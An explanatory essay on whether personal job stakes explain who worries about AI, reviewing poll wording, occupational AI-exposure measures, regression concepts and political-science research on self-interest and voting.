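# Does self-interest explain who worries about AI risk?

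## What people worry about and how surveys measure it

Public worry about artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from fear of losing a job to fear that the technology will kill everyone. Most Americans now report some form of worry, as do many people elsewhere, though levels vary by country. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey research, notes that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States or Great Britain.

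Worry about AI also varies within a country, and researchers usually explain this by personal stake, worldview or familiarity. Personal stake is the self-interested explanation, that people whose jobs AI can do worry more because they have more to lose. Worldview is a stable set of values about hierarchy, equality, individual freedom and technology that affects how a person sees risks of every kind. Familiarity is how much a person has used AI or knows about it. Testing self-interest against the other two explanations requires measuring worry and personal stake, and both are harder to measure than poll headlines suggest.

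### Four worries

Many polls ask about AI in general. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited in June 2026. In 2021 the shares were 37% and 18%. Nearly all the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the shares have been flat since. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% called the pace of AI development too fast and 8% too slow.

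Answers like these don't show what the respondent had in mind. A truck driver who expects driverless trucks, a pensioner who has just had a scam call in a cloned voice and an engineer who fears that people will lose control of AI can all tick the same box. It helps to separate worry about one's own job, about jobs in general, about harms such as fraud and misinformation, and about catastrophe. Economic worry is worry about jobs, pay or security, whether one's own or other people's. Catastrophic worry is the concern that AI could kill very many people, escape human control or end humanity.

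*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers polled by Gallup worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* put the figure at 22% in 2023, and before that it had stayed between 13% and 17%. Gallup has kept asking the same question, so the rise is probably real. Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that 53% of Americans worried in June 2026 that advances in AI could threaten work in their own household. The two figures are closer than they look, because a household may include several workers, the Reuters/Ipsos sample was not limited to workers, and having a job become obsolete is more drastic than having it put at risk.

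Political scientists distinguish pocketbook concern, about what AI will do to oneself and one's household, from sociotropic concern, about what it will do to the country or society as a whole. Dreksler and colleagues found that a minority in each country worries about AI taking their own job, and that most people in North America and Europe do not expect this to happen in the next few years. People nonetheless tend to think that AI will raise unemployment, so many expect other people to lose their jobs.

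People often worry about their own jobs and other people's at the same time. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, names the loss of jobs, including his own, as his main concern about AI. A survey question that only mentions "jobs" would count both him and a retired doctor who worries about truck drivers. Only pocketbook concern bears directly on self-interest, so a study that combines the two can't settle much about whether self-interest explains worry. Policy preferences also differ from worries. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be a very or extremely important aim of government policy on AI, but a person can want that while feeling secure themselves.

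Harms short of catastrophe are the hardest group to measure because pollsters word them so differently. Sanders (2026), writing about a February Gallup poll, reports that many workers who do not use AI have ethical objections or worry about data privacy, concerns that have little to do with losing work. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected the opposite. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

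The question asked about harm to humanity, so the 52% includes people who fear that terrorists will design a pathogen with AI as well as those who fear scams or faked videos. Respondents who feared both misuse and autonomous AI had to choose one, so the 33% doesn't include everyone who worries about autonomous AI. Worry is much more common when pollsters ask about autonomous AI by itself. Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in the same month, worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

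Catastrophe was the most widely shared worry. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 38% "very" and 35% "somewhat" concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The interviews followed a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the figure. The phrase "could potentially threaten" is also easy to agree with, since even someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred can consistently do so.

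### What the wording does

Two polls from April 2023 show how much the choice of question can change the result. Both are too old to be a guide to current opinion.

YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) asked 20,810 American adults a single question and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Later the same month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on their life and on society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The two polls could be used to support very different claims, that nearly half the country feared extinction or that nearly three-quarters hardly thought about AI.

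Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who wrote up the Rethink Priorities poll, pointed out that "how concerned are you about the possibility" can be read in at least three ways: as asking how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious the respondent feels. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is very unlikely, but also the worst thing that could happen, can honestly answer "very concerned" under the second reading. "How much do you worry in your daily life" is a narrower question about a feeling and how much of daily life it takes up. People can go for months without feeling worried about something they would call a grave danger if a pollster asked.

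Dreksler and colleagues distinguish between what people think, feel and do about something. The great majority of the roughly 1,800 survey questions about AI in their database concern what people think. Polls about AI therefore mostly record beliefs and judgements, and "worry" in a headline often refers to one of these.

Elsey and Moss tried to separate the readings by asking about likelihood separately. From their Rethink Priorities survey, they estimated that 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In a YouGov poll from the same period that set no time limit, 44% called extinction by AI very likely (17%) or somewhat likely (27%). The time limit must explain some of that gap, since extending it from 10 to 50 years more than doubled the share in the Rethink Priorities survey. The different answer scales may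 also explain some of it. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

The two polls used different verbs and also asked about different things: YouGov asked about extinction, while Rethink Priorities asked about negative effects of any sort. Their samples differed too. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and then adjusted the answers statistically to match the adult population. Comparing the two polls is therefore not a clean test of wording, which would require randomly splitting one sample and asking each half a different question.

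Other surveys from the same months differ just as widely. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good. A couple of months later, Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good and 31% expecting more harm. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may bring hostile robots to mind, and Rethink Priorities had offered a more finely graded set of answers. Elsey and Moss could not say which difference mattered.

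Concern may well have grown between 2023, when YouGov found 46% worried, and 2026, when Quinnipiac found 73%, but the 27-point gap is a poor measure of how much, because the two pollsters asked different questions. YouGov asked about AI that *will* end the human race, and Quinnipiac about AI that *could potentially* threaten its survival. Repeated questions such as Pew's and Gallup's are a far better guide to change. On those questions, general concern has barely moved since 2023, while fear for one's own job has climbed.

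The survey question also determines which worry a study explains. In the Rethink Priorities data, daily worry was more strongly associated with expecting net harm from AI than with expecting extinction. A researcher who uses daily worry to measure worry about catastrophe will mostly be studying other concerns.

### How researchers measure a personal stake

A worker's stake in AI can come from outside, when researchers score the occupation, or from the worker's own account.

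The outside measure is occupational exposure, a score for how many of a job's tasks AI can do or is already doing. Most versions start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks in each occupation. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, whose 2023 scores became the standard, had the language model GPT-4 judge whether such a model could halve the time each task takes with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance. For example, an imaginary job that is half report-writing (score 1), three-tenths checking records in a company system (0.5) and one-fifth visiting sites (0) has an exposure of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.

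Edward Felten and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. According to *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), Felten's team first had experts rate AI's progress in applications such as image recognition and language modelling. They then paid online workers to judge how closely each application related to human abilities, from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness, and added up the abilities each occupation requires.

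Both scores measure what AI could do. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has built a measure of what people use AI for, called "observed exposure". A task counts if Eloundou's scores rate it as feasible and Claude's records show enough work-related use of it. Use counts in full when the person hands the whole task to the AI, and half when they work on it together. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's observed coverage was 33%. Programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had none.

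Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, compared Eloundou's scores with Anthropic's across 756 occupations and found a correlation of 0.64. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 a perfect one.) That is fair agreement, but it is a little inflated because Anthropic uses Eloundou's ratings as a filter. A task that GPT-4 rated zero in 2023 doesn't count in Anthropic's measure, however much people use AI for it.

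Rankings of jobs by AI exposure, which are what matter for explaining who worries, are more reliable than absolute levels. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine AI models score the same British jobs under the same instructions. The models put the jobs in broadly similar order, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another. The half-credit given to tasks that need extra software affects the level about as much. Using Eloundou's scores, Mouchel and colleagues calculate that 36.2 million American workers are in occupations above 0.5. That number drops to 5.5 million if those tasks get no credit and rises to 74.1 million if they get full credit. The claim that a third of workers are exposed therefore depends heavily on judgement, while the claim that accountants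 are more exposed than roofers is fairly safe.

University graduates have high exposure on nearly all the recent scores because language models work on text, code and data, as do most people in jobs that require a degree. Earlier waves of automation affected routine and manual work, and the older scores reflect this. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that Frey and Osborne's 2017 index of automation risk has a correlation of −0.56 with occupational wages, compared with 0.54 for Felten's scores and 0.42 for Eloundou's. In Anthropic's data, 17.4% of workers in the most exposed quarter hold a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of workers with no exposure. The exposed group also earns 47% more on average and is more likely to be female. Any comparison of exposed and unexposed workers therefore also reflects differences in education, pay and gender.

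Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stress that researchers do not agree on what a high exposure score means for an occupation. The occupation might vanish, change, or become better paid because each worker gets more done. An exposed worker who expects higher pay has a self-interested reason to welcome AI.

That is why some researchers ask workers directly about perceived job threat, meaning a worker's own belief that AI will replace or damage their job. Gallup's question about obsolescence comes close to measuring this. Perceived threat can be higher or lower than exposure scores suggest. A programmer near the top of every exposure ranking may feel quite safe. Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, would probably have a low exposure score, since Anthropic lists operating farm machinery among the tasks language models can't do, and driving a truck is similar work. But he fears self-driving vehicles,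 which these scores leave out.

Perceived threat measures what people believe about their own situation, and those beliefs presumably shape their opinions. But perceived threat is itself an opinion about AI. Someone who is gloomy about the technology in general will tend to say that it threatens both his job and society, so the two answers will be correlated even if neither caused the other. Exposure scores avoid this problem because they are based on job titles, but they are crude.

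### Coefficients, controls and variance explained

Research on who worries about AI risk mostly uses regression, a method for estimating how one quantity changes with others.

A *regression coefficient* is a slope, the difference in the outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in the predictor. Anthropic compared its exposure measure with the US government's forecasts of job growth and found that forecast growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 percentage points of extra exposure, a coefficient of −0.06. If a researcher scored both worry and exposure from 0 to 100 and got a coefficient of 0.1 (an invented figure), workers in a completely exposed job would score 10 points higher on worry than workers in a job with no exposure.

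A *control variable* is something the researcher holds constant in order to compare similar people. Exposed workers are more often graduates, and graduates may see technology differently for reasons unrelated to their jobs, so a raw comparison mixes the effects of exposure and education. Controlling for education in a regression amounts to comparing graduates with graduates and non-graduates with non-graduates. Rethink Priorities, for example, controlled for age, race, sex, region, education, income and party when it examined which beliefs about AI go together.

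Adding controls can overturn a finding. Henseke and colleagues found that British job postings fell more in exposed occupations after 2022, whichever of nine AI models scored the exposure. But exposed jobs are also jobs that people can do from home. When the researchers allowed home-workable jobs to follow a different trend, estimates using seven of the nine models' scores were significant in the opposite direction, and the pooled estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

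Adding a control can hide a real effect. If exposure makes people feel threatened, and feeling threatened makes them worry, then controlling for perceived threat removes the path by which exposure works. The coefficient on exposure will shrink even though exposure matters.

*Variance explained*, written R², is the share of the differences between people's answers that the predictors account for. Without the predictors, the best guess for every respondent's worry score is the average. R² is the proportion by which the sum of squared errors falls when the guesses use the predictors instead.

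R² = 1 − (squared errors with the predictors ÷ squared errors with the average alone)

If the first total is 100 and the second 90, R² is 0.10. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation, so given the 0.64 correlation between Eloundou's scores and Anthropic's, each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

A coefficient can look fairly large even when R² is tiny. If both scores in the invented example have a standard deviation (a typical spread) of 25 points, exposure accounts for only 1% of the variance in worry, even though the 10-point gap between the most and least exposed workers is real. Nearly all the differences in worry between respondents come from other things. No explanation will reach an R² near 1 in opinion research, because people answer single survey questions somewhat haphazardly, so it makes more sense to compare the R² of different explanations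 for the same question.

Despite its name, variance explained does not establish a cause. People who like technology may choose jobs that involve a lot of it. This effect, called selection, would produce a link between exposure and opinion even if no one's job had changed their mind about AI.

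## The case for self-interest

Self-interest is the obvious explanation for economic worry about AI. A translator who sees software doing her work has a reason to fear for her income that a lifeguard doesn't. But after decades of research on other issues, political scientists mostly concluded that personal stakes explain little of people's political views.

### How risk becomes opinion

*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard model in political economy, in which labour market risk changes workers' economic interests, and those interests shape what they want from government and how they vote.

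The arithmetic behind the model is simple. Let *w* be a worker's wage, *b* the income she would have after losing her job (from benefits or a worse job) and *p* the chance of losing it. Her expected income is

E = (1 − p) × w + p × b

Suppose, hypothetically, that a worker earns $60,000 a year, would receive $20,000 in unemployment benefit if she lost her job, and has a 5% chance of losing it. Her expected income is $58,000. If AI raises that chance to 15%, her expected income falls to $54,000 even though her pay hasn't changed, so the model predicts that she will worry well before any layoff. It also predicts a change in what she wants from government. An extra $5,000 in unemployment benefit is worth $250 a year to her when the risk is 5%, and $750 when it is 15%. Retraining would also help by raising what she could earn in her next job, as would a tax on automation if it slowed her employer's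 use of AI.

AI can also raise *w*. In this example, a pay rise of about $4,700 would make up the loss. A cautious worker would want more, because they prefer a steady income to a gamble with the same average.

All this assumes that workers know their own risk and trace it to the right cause. Magistro and colleagues cast doubt on this, writing that technology has done more than anything else to hollow out middle-skilled work but that political parties have mostly blamed trade and immigration.

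### Weak effects on other issues

Kinder and Kiewiet (1979), in *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, used surveys of individual voters to test the pocketbook idea on congressional elections from 1956 to 1976. People who were unhappy with their finances, or whom unemployment had recently affected, were little inclined to punish the president's party. Voters' views of national business conditions mattered more, and their views of which party would manage the economy better mattered more still. Economists already knew that the president's party loses seats in bad times, but the surveys did not support the natural explanation that people who had lost money or work were taking revenge.

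In *Sociotropic Politics* (1981), the two political scientists looked harder for a pocketbook effect and found only weak evidence of one. Voters whose experience of unemployment worsened between 1972 and 1974 were somewhat more likely to switch to the Democrats, who were then out of the White House. Unemployment seemed to affect presidential votes in 1972 and 1976, but the 1976 effect disappeared once they controlled for age, race, sex and socio-economic status.

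Kinder and Kiewiet cite studies of school busing, the Vietnam War and the 1970s energy crisis that also found personal concerns had negligible political consequences. David Sears, who worked on several of those studies, reviewed the wider research with Carolyn Funk in 1991. They found that self-interest mostly had weak effects, with personal tax burdens among the few clear exceptions. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib in 2015, says he has spent over a thousand hours with the data and agrees. He has his graduate students look for cases where self-interest strongly predicts political views, and most of them find nothing or almost nothing.

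*Hands Off My Obamacare*, a 2020 study, tested whether self-interest takes over from opinions when a choice costs people money. It used Gallup polls of more than a million people between 2014 and early 2018 to study the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform that made people choose between buying insurance and paying a fine. Symbolic attitudes, which are long-held loyalties and values such as attachment to a party, dominated these decisions, according to PoliSciData's *Symbolic Attitudes Dominate Health Insurance Decisions, Study Shows*.

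Self-interest has a poor record of predicting political attitudes, but most of that evidence concerns votes and views on policy. A man who loses his job will vote against the government only if he thinks it was responsible. He can worry that AI will take his job without blaming the government, so self-interest ought to predict pocketbook concern about AI better than it has predicted votes.

### Better data and clearer stakes

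The early researchers also had poor measures of people's circumstances. In the 1976 survey that Kinder and Kiewiet used, the original coding grouped unemployment with every other complaint about work, such as sales clerks' contempt for the public. Only about half the answers in that category concerned unemployment, so the interviews needed recoding.

Random error of this kind flattens a regression slope. If half the variation in a measure of hardship is random error, the estimated effect of hardship will be about half its true size, and a bigger sample won't correct this.

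Healy, Persson and Snowberg (2017), in *Digging into the Pocketbook*, removed much of the noise by using tax records to link Sweden's 2010 election study, which interviewed 2,736 people, to each household's income in every year of the government's four-year term. With the survey answers alone, they reproduced the usual finding that voters care more about the national economy than about their own finances. When they added the tax records, the two mattered equally. Party loyalty also biased people's judgements of the national economy twice as much as judgements of their own finances. That may be why national judgements had seemed to predict votes so well, since loyal supporters of the government will both praise the economy and vote for the government.

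This evidence comes from one election in one small country, but it seriously challenges the older work, because Swedish voters look just like American ones when researchers rely on surveys alone.

Measures of occupational exposure are noisy, as the old measures of hardship were. If Eloundou's scores and Anthropic's were equally imprecise measures of the same underlying stake, their correlation of 0.64 would mean that using either one shrinks the estimated slope to about 64% of its true size. A real 10-point gap in worry between the most and least exposed workers would then look like about 6 points. The shrinkage could be worse, since both scores miss some of the same things.

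Another way around the problem is to study a group whose stakes changed at a known time. Elinder, Jordahl and Poutvaara (2008), in *Selfish and Prospective*, did this with Swedish parents. Before the 1994 election the Social Democrats proposed budget cuts that would hurt parents of young children, and before the 1998 election they made generous promises to the same group. Parents of older children had little at stake either time. The economists compared how the two groups' votes changed, to cancel out anything that affected all parents alike. They found clear evidence that voters responded to what they stood to gain or lose. Voters did so when the party made its promises, and did not respond further when the reforms took effect. Worry about AI is also mostly about losses that have not happened yet, so this finding gives some support to explaining it by self-interest.

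The Swedish parents could see how the proposals would affect them. In *When Self-Interest Matters*, Chong, Citrin and Conley (2001) tested how much that clarity matters. They asked a national sample of Americans about Social Security reform, the tax deduction for mortgage interest and health benefits for domestic partners. Before answering on each issue, people were randomly assigned to hear a prompt about personal costs and benefits, a prompt about the effect on society or on values, or no prompt.

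People followed their own interest more when their stake was clear or when the prompt drew attention to it. Prompts about society weakened the effect but did not remove it. People with little at stake relied more on their values, and prompts about society or group loyalties swayed them more easily. The student notes in Wikisum's *Chong, Citrin, and Conley* criticize the study because only the mortgage question had separate prompts for each side's arguments. On the other two issues the researchers combined the two sides, which probably made appeals to society look weaker than they are.

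A high exposure score is not enough for self-interest to shape someone's opinion of AI. A paralegal whose firm has said nothing about AI may have a large stake without knowing it. Based on these results, her opinion should then depend mostly on her values.

### What counts as an interest

The psychologists Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban have a more basic objection to the consensus, which *The American Voter Revisited* (2008) states as "self-interest is not a major determinant of issue attitudes or voting choices." They quote that line in ProSocial World's *We Like to Think People Vote Against Their Self Interest*. Their book, *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind*, argues that self-interest appears to have little effect because researchers define it too narrowly and then control for the traits that reflect it.

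Chong and colleagues define self-interest in a typically narrow way, as "the tangible, relatively immediate, personal or family benefits of a policy". Weeden and Kurzban look instead at how education, income, religiosity, sexual orientation and way of life divide people on issues such as immigration and abortion. In their view, graduates have a lasting interest in a job market that rewards degrees, even if no single policy produces it. A study that measures self-interest by a narrow marker, such as unemployment, and controls for income and education leaves out much of the self-interest it is meant to test.

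Caplan wrote in his lecture notes that the unemployed were "not much more in favor" of relief than other people. Weeden and Kurzban found the unemployed about 29 percentage points more supportive of unemployment benefits than people working full time. They also found that poorer people without health insurance were 19 points more likely than wealthier people with it to think that government should provide coverage. In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, Caplan called the comparison "very misleading" because the studies behind his notes report the effect of self-interest after controlling for confounding factors.

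Both can be right about their own figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the unemployed and 30% of full-time workers have low incomes, and that a low income is associated with 30 points more support for benefits whether or not the person has a job. Income then accounts for 0.3 × 30 = 9 of the 29 points. If people are poor because they lost their jobs, those 9 points are part of the effect of unemployment, and controlling for income understates that effect. If they were already poor, the 9 points come from poverty, which is a separate reason to want benefits.

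A researcher who wants to measure the effect of unemployment should control for age and race, since losing a job changes neither. Party is harder to deal with because, as Kinder and Kiewiet noticed, hardship might change which party people identify with as well as how they vote, in which case controlling for party would erase the effect. So they controlled only for whether someone was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent, not for how strongly they identified as one.

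The 29 points therefore probably overstate the effect of unemployment itself, while an estimate that controls for current income probably understates it. Following the same people before and after they lost their jobs would give a better estimate than either.

Weeden and Kurzban are right that statistical controls can hide the effect of self-interest, but their broad definition of self-interest is harder to accept. Graduates differ from non-graduates in their upbringing, their friends and what they know, as well as in what they stand to gain. If every gap between the two groups counts as self-interest, nothing is left for worldview or familiarity to explain, and no survey could provide evidence against the theory. With AI, it makes more sense to define self-interest as the effect on a household's jobs and pay, to control for education, and to leave out controls for anything AI may already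 have changed, such as current earnings.

Asking people directly about their stake has the same problem as measuring perceived job threat. Pacific Standard's *Tell Us What You Really Think*, a review of Weeden and Kurzban's book, describes answers about affirmative action in the 1994 General Social Survey. White Americans who thought they would lose out from it opposed it more than those who felt secure. Black Americans who thought that they or a relative would lose a job or promotion to a white person supported it more than those who felt secure. General pessimism can't explain this, because it would push both groups the same way. But beliefs about discrimination could, since a black worker who thinks employers are unfair has a reason both to fear losing a promotion and to favour the policy.

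### Automation before AI

Earlier waves of automation are the closest precedent, and they affected votes. According to Magistro and colleagues, workers at greater risk of losing their jobs to automation are more likely to vote for the left or the populist right, whether researchers estimate the risk themselves or ask the workers. Which of the two they choose depends on how they understand the threat.

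People who gain from new technology also respond politically. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll studied British workers between 1997 and 2017 and found that new technology benefited people with middling and high levels of education and slightly harmed those with little. Turnout and support for the governing party both rose among those who benefited. In Germany, Schöll and Kurer found that robots and computers eliminated manufacturing and routine jobs in affected regions, but that new service and professional jobs made up for the loss. The people in the new jobs tended to support mainstream parties, so a region's politics could change without any individual changing their views.

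The centre-right coalition that took office in Sweden in 2006 cut taxes on earnings but left the tax on pensions, unemployment insurance and disability benefits unchanged. Healy and colleagues found that voters gave most weight to income changes in the government's first year, when the tax cut arrived. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, whose study The Intercept (2018) reported, divided the population into labour market "insiders" and "outsiders", and split the insiders by whether their jobs were at risk of automation. The Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party, gained most in the municipalities where outsiders' relative incomes fell furthest. Results for whole municipalities can't show that the outsiders themselves switched parties. The finding is also about lost income, which can have causes other than automation.

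The evidence on policy preferences supports the model less well. Some studies find that people who feel at high risk from technology want more social protection, but others find no link between automation risk and support for redistribution or for policies that protect jobs. These mixed results are a real weakness, because the model's most direct prediction was that people at risk would want a better safety net.

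The way automation removes jobs may explain part of it. Kurer and Gallego found that many routine workers kept their jobs until early retirement, and that routine occupations shrank mostly because more people left and fewer entered, and less because of layoffs. For someone already in such a job, *p* may have stayed low. Much of the harm fell on people employers never hired, and a survey that scores people by their current occupation would not count them as exposed.

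### What the view predicts for AI

If self-interest drives economic worry, workers in exposed jobs should worry more about AI taking jobs than otherwise similar workers in unexposed ones. The difference should be largest when they are asked about their own jobs. Retired people, who have no job to lose, should show little pocketbook concern, though they may worry for their children. Worry about jobs in general is a weaker test, because selfish people can have it too. Healy and colleagues note that some researchers think voters watch the national economy because it is a better sign of how well the government is doing than their own finances are. An accountant might likewise watch national unemployment as a warning about his own prospects.

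The link should also be stronger among people who have a clearer view of the stakes, because they have seen AI do their tasks or their employers have cut staff because of it. It should strengthen over time as more people have these experiences. Gallup's rising figures for fear of obsolescence fit this but do not test it, since fear could be rising equally in every occupation. If self-interest explains the worry, fear should rise fastest in the exposed occupations.

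People whose jobs are more exposed to AI should worry only slightly more about catastrophe than other people do. If AI ended humanity, it would kill accountants and roofers alike, however much of their work it could do. Self-interest gives everyone a reason to worry about catastrophe, so it can't explain why some people worry more than others. In Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine's *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think*, Kurzban concedes more generally that self-interest may not matter "in domains distant from everyday concerns".

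The strongest evidence against the self-interest view would be a finding that workers who have watched AI do much of their job, and who don't expect higher pay from it, are no more worried about their own work than people of the same age, sex and education in jobs AI can't affect. Workers who have never seen AI used might not worry because they don't know what they stand to lose, but that couldn't explain the result for workers who have. It would also count against the view if exposure to AI predicted worry about catastrophe as strongly as it predicted worry about one's own job. That would suggest that the exposure scores were picking up something else about exposed workers, such as their schooling or their general outlook on technology.

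## Whether workers in exposed jobs worry more

In 2023, Americans in the industries most exposed to AI were more hopeful than other workers about what it would do for them. Surveys from 2026 found that workers in exposed jobs feared replacement more than those in unexposed jobs. The self-interest view predicts the later result, but the gap is modest. The surveys' questions and samples also differ so much that it is hard to say how much has changed since 2023.

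### Exposed industries in 2023

*Workers' views on the risk of AI to their jobs* (Kochhar, 2023) compared the Pew Research Center's earlier ratings of how exposed American jobs were to AI with a Pew poll of workers, industry by industry. In professional, scientific and technical services, 52% of workers had highly exposed jobs, more than double the rate for workers overall. In accommodation and food services, 43% had jobs with little exposure.

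The poll asked respondents whether AI in the workplace would help or hurt them personally over the next 20 years. Among all workers, 19% expected more help than harm, 17% expected more harm than help, 34% expected equal amounts, and 31% were not sure. (Pew corrected these figures in January 2024, so older accounts may differ.) Workers in information and technology were more hopeful, with 32% expecting more help and 11% more harm. In hospitality, services and the arts, only 14% expected more help.

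If exposure means danger, self-interest would predict the opposite pattern. But this is a weak test, because industry is only a rough guide to a person's job. A software company's receptionist counts as a technology worker along with its programmers. Four in ten hospitality workers were not sure what AI would do to them, so the low share expecting help reflects uncertainty as well as pessimism. Many technology workers chose the field because they like technology, which could also make them hopeful.

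### Claude users in 2026

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compares worry with exposure by occupation. Maxim Massenkoff and colleagues used open-ended interviews with 80,508 people who use Claude. Claude read the answers to infer each person's occupation and whether they thought AI was already replacing their role or soon would. The researchers then plotted the share who thought so in each occupation against observed exposure, Anthropic's measure of how much of a job people already do with Claude.

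Perceived threat rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in exposure. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned this worry three times as often as people in the least exposed quarter. Software engineers, for instance, worried more than elementary school teachers.

Early-career workers were also much more likely than senior ones to fear for their jobs. That fits earlier waves of automation, when much of the harm fell on people employers never hired. Among people who said who benefits from their higher productivity, 60% of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals.

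If self-interest explains worry about AI, people who have watched AI do their work should worry more, and the interviews roughly show this. Among people whose work AI had not slowed down, those with bigger speedups feared replacement more often. People whom AI had slowed down were worried too. Some were artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help them but expected its spread to make work harder to find.

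The study has serious limits. Anthropic sells Claude, and the respondents all had personal Claude accounts and chose to take part. The interviewer never asked directly whether they feared losing their jobs, so the analysis counts only people who happened to bring it up. Claude inferred occupations partly from what people had last used a chatbot for, so it could have misclassified someone like the landscaper who was using Claude to build a music app. Such errors usually make a link look weaker than it is, so the true slope may be steeper. But the researchers fitted a simple line with no controls, so some of the slope may come from differences in age or education.

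Anthropic (2026) then surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, asking directly about jobs and linking the answers to people's usage. Respondents in occupations with higher exposure scores gave higher estimates of how much of their work AI could do. This matters for the self-interest view, which assumes that workers roughly know their own risk.

Only 10% of them thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year. That is slightly below the usual rate of job loss among Americans, though these respondents probably had steadier jobs than most. Of that 10%, 38% gave AI as the reason, or about 4% of the whole sample. Early-career workers were again the most worried. People who handed the most work over to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and about finding another job, so some of the workers closest to the technology expect to benefit from it.

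This sample was even less representative of the general population. Computing and mathematical workers made up about 30% of it, compared with 4% of American employment, and only 12% of respondents were women.

### Four countries in 2026

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) uses a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted by the polling organisation More in Common in June and July 2026. Among white-collar workers, 40.4% said it was certain, very likely or somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within ten years, compared with 28.8% of manual and service workers.

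Jacobs overstates this result in calling it a "complete alignment" with the evidence on which jobs AI can do, because a two-way split is a crude measure of exposure. The white-collar group mixes professionals and clerks with sales staff and farm owners, and the comparison can't show whether accountants worry more than managers. It also doesn't control for age or education. Most white-collar workers (57%) thought replacement was unlikely.

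Google DeepMind, which develops AI models, supported the survey, and Jacobs works both there and at the University of Oxford. The larger problem is the Indian sample, because online polling in India mostly reaches educated people in cities. Of the Indian respondents, 77% were graduates and 84% were white-collar. They were also unusually worried about automation, and 27% named it as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade.

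Pooling the four countries therefore inflates the gap. Assuming that a similar share of each sample was in work, Indians made up about 29% of the white-collar workers and 15% of the manual and service workers. If Indians in every kind of job were 20 points more likely than other respondents to expect replacement (an invented figure), this uneven mix alone would create a gap of 0.14 × 20, or about 3 points. That is about a quarter of the 11.6 points. Jacobs reports that the paper's main patterns hold in the three Western countries alone.

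Jacobs also sorted workers by whether they most valued pay, the work itself, company, or status in their jobs. People who worked mainly for pay were the most pessimistic about what AI would do to society, while people who worked for company or status were more worried about their own jobs. This fits poorly with the idea that personal stake is purely financial, since people who work for the money would then be the most afraid of losing their jobs.

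One answer is to widen the stake beyond pay. In Jacobs's model, the payment that would leave a worker no worse off without the job is

T\* = M + (N_W − N_NW) ÷ α

where M is pay, N_W is what the worker gets from the job besides money, N_NW is the same for life without the job, and α is how much the worker values extra money. A worker who cares only about pay needs T\* = M. Someone who loves the job needs more. The survey offered workers a guaranteed income in return for quitting, and a fifth of them refused even at 120% of their salary. For those people, neither an exposure score nor a pay cheque measures everything they have to lose.

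### How big the gap is

Moving from a cook's observed exposure of zero to a programmer's 75% would add

75 × 0.13 = 9.75

or about 10 points to the share who see a threat to their job. If 5% of cooks mentioned the worry (an invented figure), the line would put programmers at about 15%. Three times as many programmers as cooks would be worried, and 85% of programmers would still not have mentioned it.

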